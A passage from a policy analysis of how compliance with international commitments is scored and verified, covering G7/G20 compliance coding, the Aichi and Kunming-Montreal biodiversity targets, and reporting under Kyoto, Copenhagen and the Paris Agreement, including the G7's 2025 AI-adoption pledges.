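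Under the groups' rules, set out in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), a sentence counts as a commitment if it is discrete, precise, politically binding and about the future, and if the members agreed to it collectively. In practice, whether a sentence qualifies often depends on its verb. "Pledge", "will" and "remain determined" normally qualify, "support" and "promote" sometimes do, and "welcome", "note" and "recognize the importance" do not. Much of the New Delhi declaration on AI would not qualify.

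The analysts then choose priority commitments, because there are too many to check them all. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) covered 20 of the 148 commitments that G7 leaders made in Canada in June 2025. The main criteria are importance and a fair spread across subjects and documents. But the manual also allows analysts to consider whether members could comply within a year and whether reliable information exists, which probably favours commitments that are easier to check.

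Each member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the commitment. For the Kananaskis commitment on peace in the Middle East, six members received +1, Japan 0 and the United States −1. The average is 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625. To turn this into a percentage, the analysts add 1, divide by 2 and multiply by 100, which gives 81 per cent. If every member had only started work on a commitment, it would score 50 per cent.

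According to the Global Governance Program, a government can count as complying even if it fulfils a commitment by chance or for reasons unrelated to the summit. If analysts search every available source and find nothing, they give −1, so a government that acts in secret scores as badly as one that does nothing.

The analysts also have to define full and partial compliance for each commitment in a scoring guideline. When a promise is vague, they supply the threshold that the leaders left out. Courts did the same for the Sherman Act on a larger scale, but the governments never gave the analysts any authority and can ignore their interpretation.

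### Firmer verbs score higher, and results on dates conflict

Kirton and Rapson (2020), in *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, used these scores to test which features of a commitment are associated with compliance. They analysed 5,407 assessments, each one member's score on one commitment, covering 277 commitments from summits between 2008 and 2018. Holding other factors constant, commitments with more binding language scored 12.33 percentage points higher than the rest, and those with a specific date scored 15.12 points lower. The full model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in scores.

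These estimates are less solid than the number of assessments suggests. Whether a commitment includes a date doesn't vary by country, so for this question the sample is closer to 277 commitments than to 5,407 assessments. Kirton and Rapson recommend firmer verbs, which they think might create a shared sense of urgency, but they warn against treating the effect as definitely causal.

"Firm" also means something different here than in the study of the Paris Principles. The G20 coding is based on the strength of the verb, so "pledge" is highly binding and "support" is not. Linos and Pegram called a clause firm only if it was also precise, with no options or conditions. A pledge to seek inclusive growth would count as firm under the G20 coding but not under theirs, so the 12-point gap is not evidence that precision helps.

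Other studies from the same research network used different samples. Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov (2018), in *G20 Compliance on Commitments by Catalyst Type*, calculated average scores for commitments with particular features. Caroline Bracht and Hanh Nguyen ran separate regressions for the G7 (the G8 while Russia belonged) and the G20 in *Multiple Regressions on G7/8 Compliance Catalysts* (2018) and *Multiple Regressions on G20 Compliance Catalysts* (2018). *Creating Compliance with G20 and G7 Climate Change Commitments* (Kirton, Warren and Rapson, 2021) covered only climate commitments. Rapson and Kirton's *AI for Global Governance* has the largest data set and describes a tool for predicting which promises governments will break.

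| Study | Sample | Dates and timetables | Numerical targets | Firm verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirton and Rapson | G20, 277 commitments | 15 points lower | Not tested | 12 points higher |
| Rapson and Kirton | G20, 7,940 assessments | Odds 40% lower with a date, 37% lower with a multi-year timeframe | Odds 55% lower if the commitment mentions money | Odds 37% higher |
| Bracht and Nguyen | G20, 59 observations | Lower for multi-year timetables, no clear effect within a year | No clear effect | Not tested |
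| Bracht and Nguyen | G7/8, 243 observations | Slightly higher for multi-year timetables, only weakly significant | No clear effect | Not tested |
| Larionova and colleagues | G20, 17 commitments with a timeline and 2 with a target | Average score +0.37 | Average score +0.21 | Not tested |
| Kirton and colleagues | Climate only, 37 G20 and 92 G7 commitments | Higher for G20 deadlines of six months or less | Not tested | G20: 77% against 67%; G7: 75% against 72% |

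The percentages from Rapson and Kirton must be changes in odds, because some other percentages in the same study would push a probability above 100 per cent. G20 members fully met 54 per cent of commitments on average. From that starting point, a firm verb would raise the chance of full compliance to about 62 per cent, and a date would lower it to about 41 per cent.

Firm verbs are associated with higher compliance scores in every study that tested them, although the gap for G7 climate promises is only three points. The introduction to the climate paper gives the opposite result for the G20, but its analysis and appendix both show higher scores for firm verbs. The G20 climate comparison covers only 21 commitments, seven with firm verbs.

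Distant dates go with lower G20 compliance scores, while near dates make no difference or go with higher scores. For the G7, a multi-year timetable has a small positive effect that may well be noise. Numerical targets have hardly been tested. Larionova and colleagues counted 42 G20 commitments with a number in them, but the researchers had assessed only two. The highest average in their table, +0.64, is for commitments in which leaders promised to monitor themselves, but it is based on only four cases.

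Bracht and Nguyen also found that, among G20 commitments that named a body to act through, those with distant dates had much higher compliance scores. That would be useful to drafters, but the estimate comes from only 59 observations and, taken at face value, would put such commitments above the top of the scale.

We can infer little from this about any particular promise. When Rapson and Kirton applied their tool to the G20's 2023 summit, the 20 commitments with the lowest predicted compliance were mostly vaguely worded ones about trade and international cooperation, and only three named a year. The subject of a promise seems to matter more than whether it has a deadline.

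### Why an exact promise can score worse

Kassab and Zaki suggested that governments avoid clear wording because it makes failure easier to catch. This seems a more likely reason for dated commitments to score lower than dates making governments less compliant. If leaders promise to finish a plan by December and there is no plan in January, the analyst has little choice but to score it as a failure. If they promise to work towards a plan, a meeting or a working group will usually earn at least a 0.

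The scoring rules widen this gap. For a promise with a distant deadline, analysts work out how much a member should do in the year under review. If leaders promised in 2020 to raise US$100 billion by 2025, each member would have to raise its share of US$20 billion in the first year. A promise to "promote" investment gives analysts no yearly amount to check. The Global Governance Program is inconsistent about how to set these amounts, because elsewhere in the manual it rejects equal yearly amounts in favour of steady percentage increases. So even a number and a date leave some room for argument about whether a government is on track.

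Two other explanations are plausible, and the data cannot rule out either. Leaders may attach dates to harder tasks, such as ending fossil fuel subsidies, which would be another selection problem. Or the one-year window may be too short, so that governments that would have met a 2030 target appear to have failed in 2026. A window that is too short would explain why commitments with near deadlines have better results.

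The Kananaskis scores give a sense of how loosely worded promises fare.

| Commitment | Final score | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| "Continue to work with" poorer countries on quality infrastructure | 100% | Stopping all such work |
| "Reiterate our commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East" | 81% | Acting clearly against peace |
| Align with commitments to halt and reverse deforestation by 2030 | 75% | Policies or forest losses that make the goal unreachable |
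| "Foster a common understanding" of transnational repression | 56% | Hard to say |
| "Develop a roadmap" for standards-based critical minerals markets | 31% | No roadmap |

The leaders only reiterated a commitment on the Middle East, so, taken literally, that promise was complete as soon as they made it. The Global Governance Program itself advises that a goal such as "peace" is usually too general to count when it stands alone. The roadmap is an identifiable document, and the leaders said it would set minimum criteria for a standards-based market. Three members received −1 for it, five received 0 and none received +1. The G7 scored 50 points lower on the roadmap, which would have been the easiest promise to check.

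However, vague wording does not guarantee a high score. Analysts gave the United States −1 on the very loose Middle East promise, and the average for that promise fell from 94 per cent at the interim stage to 81 per cent. The promise on transnational repression (governments harassing people abroad) is about as vague and scored 56 per cent. The deforestation promise, the only one of the 20 with a future year in its scored wording, finished just five points below the overall average of 80 per cent.

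### High scores and shallow promises

A high score may also mean that governments promised only what they were going to do anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, raised this objection to the scholars they called the managerial school, notably Abram and Antonia Chayes. The Chayeses had observed that states mostly keep their treaties, although hardly anyone punishes violations. They blamed the lapses on ambiguous texts, limited capacity and unforeseen social or economic change, and preferred technical help, openness and better dispute settlement to sanctions.

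Downs and colleagues compared judging treaties by their compliance rates to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can still play without mistakes if it switches to easier pieces. Likewise, a treaty can have a perfect record because it requires little. They therefore proposed looking at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

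In their model of a trade deal, two states with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and each could gain for a while by cheating. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the deal, so a harsher threat is needed to prevent it. In their example, the threat of returning to high tariffs for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of high tariffs for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. States that cannot punish each other will therefore choose small cuts and comply with them.

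Several treaties fit this pattern. SALT II, an arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. That protocol is among the most precise agreements in Kassab and Zaki's sample, so a text can be precise without being deep. In world trade, commitments got deeper and enforcement got stronger too. Under the old rules, a losing state could block a ruling against it, but the World Trade Organization ended that.

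Downs and colleagues concede that their argument fails if few of the problems that treaties address tempt states to cheat. For example, governments that agree on a common format for reporting AI incidents would gain little by secretly using another one, so high compliance there would be good news. They would have more to gain by breaking a promise to hold back a powerful model until outsiders had tested it.

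They also admit that some arms treaties of the late Cold War and after, including the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, made deep cuts without enforcement clauses. They discount these treaties because the Soviet system that had built the weapons no longer existed. That reason is weak for the 1987 treaty, which was signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

The Paris Principles also fit poorly with Downs's argument. They are not binding and carry no sanctions, yet authoritarian governments adopted features that the Principles stated firmly far more often than features they omitted (81 against 42 per cent), even though the firm features created bodies that might embarrass those governments. A defender of Downs could answer that governments can easily set up an institution on paper. But the objection about who signs does not apply, because the General Assembly addressed the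 Principles to every state. It does apply to most treaties, and von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) treats it as central to any theory of compliance, since compliance data alone cannot separate states that a treaty constrains from those that joined because it required nothing new.

The Toronto researchers have tried to account for easy promises. In a 2026 addition to the manual, John Kirton sorted commitments by whether members promised to do more than before. "Promote" and "adopt" count as high ambition, while "reiterate", "sustain" and "develop a roadmap" count as low ambition. The share of ambitious commitments was 93 per cent in 1975, 51 per cent in 1996 and 60 per cent among the Kananaskis priorities. According to the Global Governance Program, the ambitious Kananaskis commitments averaged 78 per cent interim compliance and the others 35 per cent.

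The 35 per cent figure is misleading because Kirton halved the scores of the unambitious commitments to penalise them, and the manual reports the halved figure as their compliance. Without the halving, they score 70 per cent, so the real gap is 8 points. Ambitious commitments still score higher, which is the reverse of what one would expect if governments kept only easy promises. But a verb is a poor measure of a commitment's depth. "Promote" counts as ambitious, though a government can promote quantum research by carrying on as usual. The roadmap, which no member had fully delivered a year later, counts as unambitious.

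### The AI promises from Kananaskis

Two of the 20 commitments in the Kananaskis report concern AI, and both scored 88 per cent. In one, G7 leaders promised to "sustain investments" in programmes that help small and medium-sized companies adopt AI, including by supporting access to computing power. In the other, they promised to adopt AI to help build secure, resilient and affordable energy systems and supply chains. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen gave six of the eight members full marks on each. Japan and the United States received 0 on the programmes for companies, and Japan and the United Kingdom received 0 on energy.

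These scores measure compliance, which is rarely done for AI declarations. Outside analysts found public evidence of relevant action by most members and did not judge that any had failed outright. The scores are more than a government's own account, since the analysts chose the threshold and gave the marks. It is more doubtful that they amount to verification, because the analysts worked from public documents and media reports, and the details of a government's AI spending mostly come from the government itself.

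The G7's score of 88 per cent combines six full marks and two partial ones, so it does not mean that the G7 did 88 per cent of what it promised. Full marks do not reflect the size of a government's effort, and a government that spent ten times as much as another could receive the same +1. The energy promise gives no amount, so it is unclear how many projects would be enough. The scores also do not measure whether more small companies used AI or whether any power grid became more secure.

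The high scores are even weaker evidence that the summit changed anything. A government can keep a promise to "sustain" something by continuing what it is already doing, so the commitment could have had no depth in Downs's sense and still scored 100 per cent. Both promises are about spreading AI, so the scores also don't show whether governments would keep a promise to restrict it, which they would gain more from breaking.

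The leaders could have made the promise to companies much easier to check without promising more. "Sustain" already implies a floor, which is what each government was spending in June 2025. If the communiqué had published those amounts, analysts could have compared them with the next year's budgets, and a government that quietly cut its programme could no longer have cited what remained as evidence that it had kept the promise.

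## Numbers and definitions in the biodiversity targets

Almost every government has agreed to specific amounts in nature conservation, which the G7 leaders left out of their AI promise. The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty on protecting species and ecosystems, has 196 parties, and the United States is the only large country outside it. Since 2002 the parties have adopted three sets of global targets. Each set contained more that could be checked than the one before, although nearly every country was a party throughout.

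The first set of targets was a single sentence, in which governments committed to achieving "a significant reduction of the current rate of biodiversity loss" by 2010. There was little dispute in 2010 that they had failed, even though nobody had defined a significant reduction. Without a definition, success would have been much harder to establish.

The parties adopted the second set, the 20 Aichi Biodiversity Targets, in 2010. Three were due by 2015 and the rest by 2020.

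### Splitting the Aichi Targets into elements

Most Aichi Targets are long sentences that contain several demands, so assessors split them into elements, each of which deals with a separate aspect of the problem or needs its own data. Butchart, Di Marco and Watson (2016), in *Formulating Smart Commitments on Biodiversity*, counted an average of 2.8 elements per target. Target 11, on protected areas, has at least seven.

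| Element of Target 11 | Threshold | What an assessor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Conserve land and inland waters | 17% | A rule for which areas count |
| Conserve coasts and seas | 10% | A rule for which areas count |
| Conserve areas of particular importance | None | An agreed list of important areas |
| Make the network ecologically representative | None | A choice between several definitions |
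| Manage the areas effectively and equitably | None | A standard for both words |
| Connect the areas well | None | A choice between several definitions |
| Integrate them into the wider landscape | None | Some idea of what integration looks like |

Target 20 has only one element, that money for biodiversity "should increase substantially from the current levels". Money is easier to count than wildlife, so the subject does not explain the lack of a number. Governments could have written "double", and in a separate decision in 2014 they did agree to double international biodiversity funding to developing countries. Negotiators can therefore add checkable content to a consensus text after adopting it.

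### What the wording left open

Butchart and colleagues, who had worked on indicators for the targets, examined the wording of every element. They found that 14 of the 20 targets had no quantified element. Three had numerical thresholds: halving the loss of natural habitats, the two percentages in Target 11, and restoring 15 per cent of degraded ecosystems. Another three had a yes-or-no threshold, such as whether the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, was in force. Only eleven of the elements they listed, fewer than one in five, had either kind of threshold.

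Even that count is slightly too high, because it includes the demand that the conservation status of threatened species be "improved and sustained", without specifying by how much. By the stricter count in the paper's text, only Targets 16 and 17 are quantified throughout. Both concern legal and administrative steps by governments, bringing the Nagoya Protocol into force and adopting national biodiversity plans, so the easiest targets to check were the furthest removed from the state of nature.

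Many of the other elements contain hedges or undefined terms. Butchart and colleagues point to "as appropriate" in the target on integrating biodiversity into national accounting, and "where feasible" in the target on bringing habitat loss close to zero. Target 10 asks governments to minimise the pressures on coral reefs and other ecosystems that climate change affects. Since climate change affects nearly all ecosystems, that target arguably covers all of conservation.

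Butchart and colleagues also found redundant wording in a third of the targets, such as "all natural habitats, including forests". Redundancy probably doesn't make the targets much harder to check, and they treat it as a lesser problem. They suspect it comes from negotiation, because groups concerned with forests, fisheries or water each want their subject named. The drafting changes in the Antalya AI pledge mostly made the text acceptable by removing detail. Negotiators of the Aichi Targets also added clauses, and when a target has seven elements, it is unclear how many of them governments must meet to succeed.

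The analysis is a close reading by three specialists, who did not test whether clearer elements fared better. They cite a 2014 assessment by Derek Tittensor and colleagues, which found no suitable indicators for 23 elements across 12 targets, a large share of the total. But the assessment does not separate elements that lacked indicators because of their wording from those that lacked them because nobody had collected the data.

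### Do clearer elements make more progress?

For *Relating characteristics of global biodiversity targets to reported progress* (2019), Green, Buchanan and colleagues invited 441 people who had worked with the Aichi Targets, including every government's official contact for the convention, to score the targets in an online survey in January 2018. Forty-nine took part, most of them from the UN's group of Western countries. They scored 54 elements of the targets from 0 to 10 on six criteria, and each element received between 20 and 34 scores. The study left out a criterion for deadlines because every target had a deadline, so it cannot add to the conflicting evidence from the G7 and G20 on whether deadlines help.

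Green and colleagues then compared each element's median score with its progress, according to two assessments. The fourth *Global Biodiversity Outlook*, a 2014 review by the convention's secretariat, graded progress from 1 to 5. A 2018 draft from IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity science, graded it poor, moderate or good. The researchers used ordinal logistic regression, a method for ranked outcomes with no fixed distance between ranks.

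The regression coefficients are natural logarithms of odds ratios. The coefficient for "measurable" against the 2014 review is 0.909, so an element that scored one point higher for measurability had about 2.5 times the odds of being in a higher progress category. For example, if an element had an even chance of reaching at least grade 3, one that scored a point higher would have had a chance of about 71 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.6 times the odds.

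| Criterion | What the experts judged | Odds multiplier per point, 2014 review | Odds multiplier per point, IPBES draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Whether governments could feasibly achieve it | 8.1 | 17.9 |
| Scalable | Whether it applies globally, regionally and nationally | 4.5 (borderline) | 7.5 |
| Unambiguous | Whether it has a single clear meaning | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Measurable | Whether data existed or could exist by 2020 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
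| Specific | Whether objectives and terms are well defined | 2.4 (borderline) | 2.2 (not significant) |
| Ambitious | Whether it aims high enough to halt biodiversity loss | 0.5 (not significant) | 0.4 (not significant) |

"Specific" did become significant when Green and colleagues reran the IPBES comparison with a different model, so they report some evidence for it. The result for ambition is weak because the experts gave nearly all the elements similar scores on it, which left little variation for a regression to use.

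The study is less relevant here than it could be, because "measurable" and "unambiguous" only partly describe how a target is drafted. The experts judged whether data on an element were available or obtainable, which depends on the subject as much as on the wording. A vague clause about forests, which satellites can observe, could score higher than a precise clause about traditional knowledge.

Many of the criteria were also strongly correlated, and Green and colleagues modelled them one at a time. Experts often found the same elements both clear and realistic, so separate models cannot show whether clarity was associated with progress independently of feasibility. This is partly a limit of the data, because about 45 elements from 20 targets would not support a very elaborate model.

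A more serious problem is that the experts gave their scores more than three years after the 2014 review. Green and colleagues had chosen them because they knew the targets well, and by 2018 an element that had made no progress would hardly have looked achievable by 2020. This may explain why "realistic" has by far the largest multipliers. Knowing the results could also have affected the scores for clarity, though probably less.

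The treatment of missing data matters most for verification. Assessors graded progress as unknown for nine of the 54 elements in the IPBES draft and three in the 2014 review because they had no suitable data. Green and colleagues dropped those elements, which is reasonable in a study of progress, but a study of whether vague wording prevents measurement would need to explain them. If most of the nine had scored low for clarity, that would be direct evidence that vague elements go unmeasured. The article does not include this comparison, but a researcher could make it from the appendices, which give the progress category and median scores for each element.

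Its most useful evidence may be a comparison within Target 11, where the parties, deadline and broad subject are the same. The two elements with percentages had high scores, while four elements about the location and management of protected areas had much lower ones. In its 2014 review, the secretariat expected governments to reach the percentage for land by 2020 but thought they were unlikely to achieve those four elements.

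Even so, wording is not the only difference, because managing a protected area well is harder than drawing its boundary. The percentages may also have drawn effort away from the rest of the target. Green and colleagues cite research showing that protected areas are often in remote, mountainous places under little pressure, and that many lie outside the ranges of threatened species. A government could add such land to its total cheaply.

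Researchers' attention was also uneven. Of the 294 publications on the Aichi Targets that Green and colleagues found, 61 per cent referred explicitly to Target 11 and only 5 per cent to Target 20. Conservation scientists had studied protected areas long before 2010, so Target 11's percentage goals cannot explain all of the difference.

### A number without a definition

Governments could count both protected areas and "other effective area-based conservation measures" toward Target 11. The latter are places that conserve nature without being parks or reserves, such as some community forests and military land. The parties did not define the second term until 2018, eight years after they adopted the target and two years before the deadline.

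A hypothetical country has parks on 13 per cent of its land and well-conserved army training grounds on another 6 per cent. It meets the 17 per cent target only if the training grounds count. According to Green and colleagues, the lack of a definition prevented governments from assessing how much conserved land they had outside parks and from adopting policies to add more.

The number was still somewhat useful, because assessors could add up the protected areas alone to get a minimum. A country with 20 per cent of its land in parks had met the target under any definition, but assessors could not say that a country with 13 per cent had missed it.

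The goal of restoring 15 per cent of degraded ecosystems does not define "degraded". Without agreement on which ecosystems are degraded, nobody knows the total that the 15 per cent refers to, and a government can raise its percentage by classifying less land as degraded. Butchart and colleagues listed both "degraded ecosystems" and "restoration" among the terms that are hard to define.

The secretariat published its final assessment in 2020, in the fifth *Global Biodiversity Outlook*. Governments had fully achieved none of the 20 targets and had partially achieved six. The secretariat split the targets into 60 elements, of which governments had achieved seven and made progress on 38. Thirteen had made no progress or moved in the wrong direction, and progress on two was unknown. Dialogue Earth's *World falling short on its commitments to nature* describes the targets as "almost entirely missed".

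Only two of the 60 elements were rated unknown, which suggests that assessors can still publish a judgement when the wording is vague, though the wording affects what kind of judgement they can make. If an element had a threshold, they could say whether governments had reached it. Otherwise, they could usually say only which way things were moving, and "progress" covers anything from a token step to a near miss.

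### The Kunming-Montreal framework

In December 2022 the parties adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which has four goals for 2050 and 23 targets for 2030. Seven of the targets include an amount. For example, governments are to conserve 30 per cent of land and sea and halve the rate at which invasive species arrive and establish themselves. The negotiation required consensus among nearly all the world's governments, so the need for broad consensus does not by itself keep numbers out of a text.

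The parties also adopted a monitoring framework alongside the targets, which they had not done in 2010. It has five kinds of indicator, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Draft global report on collective progress* (2026). Headline indicators cover the main subject of each goal or target, and every party is supposed to report them. Binary indicators come from questions in the reporting template and count how many governments have taken a given step. Component and complementary indicators are optional and more detailed, and parties may add their own national indicators.

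A common template corrected a weakness of the Aichi period, when national reports were so hard to combine that the secretariat's reviews relied mostly on scientific literature and independent analysis. By 2020, only about half of the parties had set national targets in line with the global ones. By mid-2026, 162 parties had done so, with 3,693 national targets between them.

The numbers are global, however. Under the framework, each party chooses its own national targets and reports progress against those. If every party pledged to conserve 20 per cent of its territory and did so, the world would miss the 30 per cent target without any party breaking its pledge. The framework sets a global total without dividing it among the parties, much as developed countries did with their joint US$100 billion climate goal. This may well be why governments agreed to such firm numbers, since one that would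 have refused a 30 per cent duty of its own could accept a shared one.

### What the 2026 review could measure

The parties scheduled global reviews of the framework for 2026 and 2030. The Convention on Biological Diversity (2026) announced in March that 125 parties had met the first review's 28 February 2026 deadline for national reports. The secretariat then compiled a global report, *State of Biodiversity Action*. *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026), which summarizes the report's revised draft, gives the share of parties that supplied any quantitative data for each target. These shares allow a rough test of whether targets with numbers are measured more.

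| Target | Amount in the text | Parties reporting quantitative data |
|---|---|---|
| 19, finance | US$200 billion a year by 2030, including US$20 billion a year in international funds by 2025 | 68% |
| 3, protected areas | 30% of land and sea | 65% |
| 2, restoration | 30% of degraded ecosystems | 39% |
| 18, harmful subsidies | Cut by US$500 billion a year | 37% |
| 7, pollution | Halve excess nutrients and pesticide risk | 30% |
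| 6, invasive species | Halve the rate of introduction | 27% |
| 16, consumption | Halve food waste | 19% |
| 4, threatened species | None | 68% |
| 10, farming, fisheries and forestry | None | 57% |
| 17, biosafety | None | 8% |

The average is 41 per cent for the seven targets that include an amount and 27 per cent for the other sixteen, but the range within each group is far wider than the gap between them. Finance and protected areas account for much of that gap, and without them the average for targets with an amount falls to 30 per cent. Governments already kept statistics on aid and protected land before 2022. They also kept lists of threatened species, which may be why Target 4 ties for first place without an amount. The food waste target has an amount, but there is little data on food waste. Across these 23 targets, whether governments were already counting something seems to matter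 more than whether the text includes an amount.

Reporting on the compulsory headline indicators was also patchy. Uptake ranged from 78 per cent of reporting parties for protected area coverage to 7 per cent for Target 22, on participation and rights. No party reported on every indicator. Two indicators had no operational method, so the parties had agreed on their names before anyone could calculate them. The secretariat judged that the headline data were not representative or consistent enough to support firm conclusions about collective progress.

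Old problems with definitions also persisted. The target for restoring degraded ecosystems rose from 15 to 30 per cent between 2010 and 2022, but the summary still lists inconsistent definitions of degradation and restoration as an obstacle to monitoring. On protected areas, it reports that parties are at an early stage in monitoring the other conservation measures that were not defined until 2018.

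The secretariat nevertheless gave each target an overall score between 0 and 1, based half on indicators and half on national targets. The national half combines a percentage for how well the national targets cover the global one with the percentage of them that governments consider on track. The published figures for all 23 targets fit a rule in which each percentage counts as 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether it falls in the top, middle or bottom third of the range across all targets. Under this rule, the overall score is the average of the indicator score and the product of those two values.

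Target 8, on climate change, has the highest score of all, although only 18 per cent of parties had supplied quantitative data on it, because data availability does not enter the score. Governments rated 43 per cent of their relevant national targets as on track or achieved, which earned full marks because the highest figure for any target was only 50 per cent. Coverage was also in the top third, and the indicator score was 0.5, so the total is (1 × 1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75. Target 8 is presumably the exception in Carbon Brief's headline *World falling short on 22 of 23 nature targets for 2030* (2026), but it seems a stretch to say that the world is on course for it.

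Governments also control most of the evidence. They assess their own progress, and they either calculate the headline indicators from national data or validate figures from global sources. By the definition of verification used here, the new system is in one respect weaker than the Aichi reviews, which relied on independent science because the official reports were so poor. The new reports are far easier to compare but also depend more on the parties being assessed. IPBES is preparing an independent assessment of the state of nature, which should be ready for the 2030 review and may partly offset this dependence.

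The review's mandate keeps it from singling out any country. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Mechanisms for planning, monitoring, reporting and review* (2025), which set the review's terms, provides that parties "may" take the outcome into account "as appropriate". In August 2026, negotiators were still arguing about how much they could rely on the global report. In a draft from the convention's implementation body, the report provides a "[sound] basis" for the review. The square brackets mark a word the parties had not yet agreed on.

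Ministers and officials meeting in Yerevan, Armenia, in October adopted a response called the Yerevan Pathway. It sets no new targets and, according to Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026), lists better monitoring among its priorities. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) adds that governments want to reform harmful subsidies and increase support for developing countries.

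The review came closest to pass-or-fail verdicts on two milestones due in 2025, which required governments to identify harmful subsidies and raise international finance to US$20 billion a year. In the July summary, the secretariat judged that governments had probably missed both, though it was waiting for complete figures on finance. By the time of the conference, Xinhua reported, the global report had found that developed countries had failed to meet the finance commitment. Such a clear finding would have been unlikely under the Aichi target, which called for finance to "increase substantially".

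But the US$20 billion target, like the climate goal, was not divided into national shares. The shortfall became a major dispute in Yerevan, and some developed countries responded by calling for more countries to contribute.

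## Reporting duties in the climate agreements

Governments in Yerevan could argue about who owed the missing biodiversity money because nobody had divided the total between them. Climate negotiators did divide a total in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but they turned to voluntary pledges in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party picks its own target but must submit it and report on it.

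### From assigned targets to chosen ones

The Kyoto Protocol gave each of just under 40 industrialised parties a numerical emissions target. Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 8 per cent below that. Its budget for the five years from 2008 to 2012 would be 5 × 92 = 460 million tonnes. It could buy unused allowances from other countries. If it was still 20 million tonnes over, a compliance committee would take 26 million tonnes (the excess plus 30 per cent) off its next budget and stop it selling allowances.

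Expert teams reviewed each country's yearly emissions inventory, and if a country did not correct a fault, the reviewers could replace its figure with a cautious estimate of their own. This was closer to verification than most later arrangements, although the reviewers still relied on national statistics. In practice the committee mostly dealt with bookkeeping. In 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading for some months because Greece's system for compiling its inventory was inadequate.

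All 36 countries that stayed in for the full period met their targets, nine of them by buying allowances or credits. Downs and colleagues would have given this record little weight, because much of the spare room under the targets came from the collapse of heavy industry in former communist countries before the negotiations. Canada, which was heading for a large overshoot, gave notice in 2011 and withdrew before the period ended. Japan and Russia stayed but refused a target for the next period, so they had no future budget from which a penalty could be deducted.

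Fewer than 30 governments negotiated the Copenhagen Accord in the last hours of the 2009 summit. A handful of others, including Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, objected, so the conference only "took note" of it. Countries could then submit any pledge they chose, and dozens did, including the two largest emitters, neither of which had a Kyoto target in force. The United States offered a cut "in the range of" 17 per cent from 2005 levels by 2020. China offered to lower its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 40 to 45 per cent. Both pledges can be checked, but governments had not agreed on accounting rules, and some pledges depended on what other countries did. American emissions were more than 17 per cent below the 2005 level in 2020, when the pandemic had closed much of the economy, but the cut had been well short of that in 2019.

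Under the Paris Agreement, every party "shall" prepare, communicate and maintain a target, known as a nationally determined contribution, which it "intends" to achieve. A party therefore breaches the treaty by failing to submit a target, but not by missing one. The last-minute change from "shall" to "should" in Article 4.4 likewise kept the content of targets out of the binding duties.

| | Kyoto | Copenhagen | Paris |
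|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a target? | Industrialised parties | Any country that sent one in | Every party |
| Who chose it? | Negotiators, party by party | Each country | Each party |
| Is missing it a breach? | Yes | No | No |
| What must parties report? | Yearly inventories, for those with targets | Results every two years, with the details left for later | A transparency report every two years |
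| Who judges? | Expert teams and a committee with penalties | Nobody | Expert teams on the reports, a committee on missing ones |

The Paris Agreement resembles Gilligan's case, in which each state commits to its own maximum, and nearly every government joined. Critics could no longer say that a country had broken its word on emissions, but about three times as many countries took on a duty to publish the figures from which critics could work out whether they had kept it.

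### What a transparency report contains

Every party except the poorest and smallest must submit a biennial transparency report with an inventory of the greenhouse gases it emitted and absorbed, and the information needed to follow progress towards its target. Developed countries must also report the money, technology and training they have given to poorer ones. Sections on adapting to climate change, and on the help that developing countries need or have received, are optional.

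In the progress part, a party names its own indicators and compares their latest values with the starting point. The results are hard to add up because parties chose different kinds of target. A country that promises to cut emissions per unit of GDP by 20 per cent over a decade, and whose economy grows by 50 per cent, will meet its target even if its emissions rise by 20 per cent (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). An outsider can check this exactly, but has to assume growth rates for both countries to combine it with a neighbour's promise to keep emissions below a forecast.

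The detailed rules, which parties agreed in Katowice, Poland, in 2018, allow developing countries to report less if they need to "in the light of their capacities". These countries can usually report on three gases instead of seven, use inventory data that are three years old instead of two, and leave out projections of future emissions. Each country decides for itself whether it needs these allowances, and reviewers may not question its decision.

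The provision that lets countries relax some reporting requirements resembles the clause for "those Parties ready to do so", which let governments excuse themselves from a date, but it is much better drafted. The rules state which requirements a country can relax and by how much. The country must name each allowance it uses, explain what it lacks and estimate when it will catch up, so readers of its report can see what is missing and why. Hedges of this kind do little to weaken verification, and they probably made it easier for poorer governments to accept a common system.

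### Who reads the reports

A team of technical experts first reviews each report, checking whether it follows the rules, considering the party's progress towards its target, and recommending improvements. The team may not judge whether the target is ambitious enough or whether national policies are adequate, and unlike the Kyoto teams, it cannot substitute its own figures. According to EnviroNews Nigeria, the process is officially meant to be facilitative, non-intrusive and respectful of national sovereignty.

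The next stage, called "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress", is public. Other governments send written questions, and the party then presents its report and answers more questions in a meeting. According to UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026), an article by the UN climate secretariat, 37 countries did this in Bonn in June 2026, the most so far.

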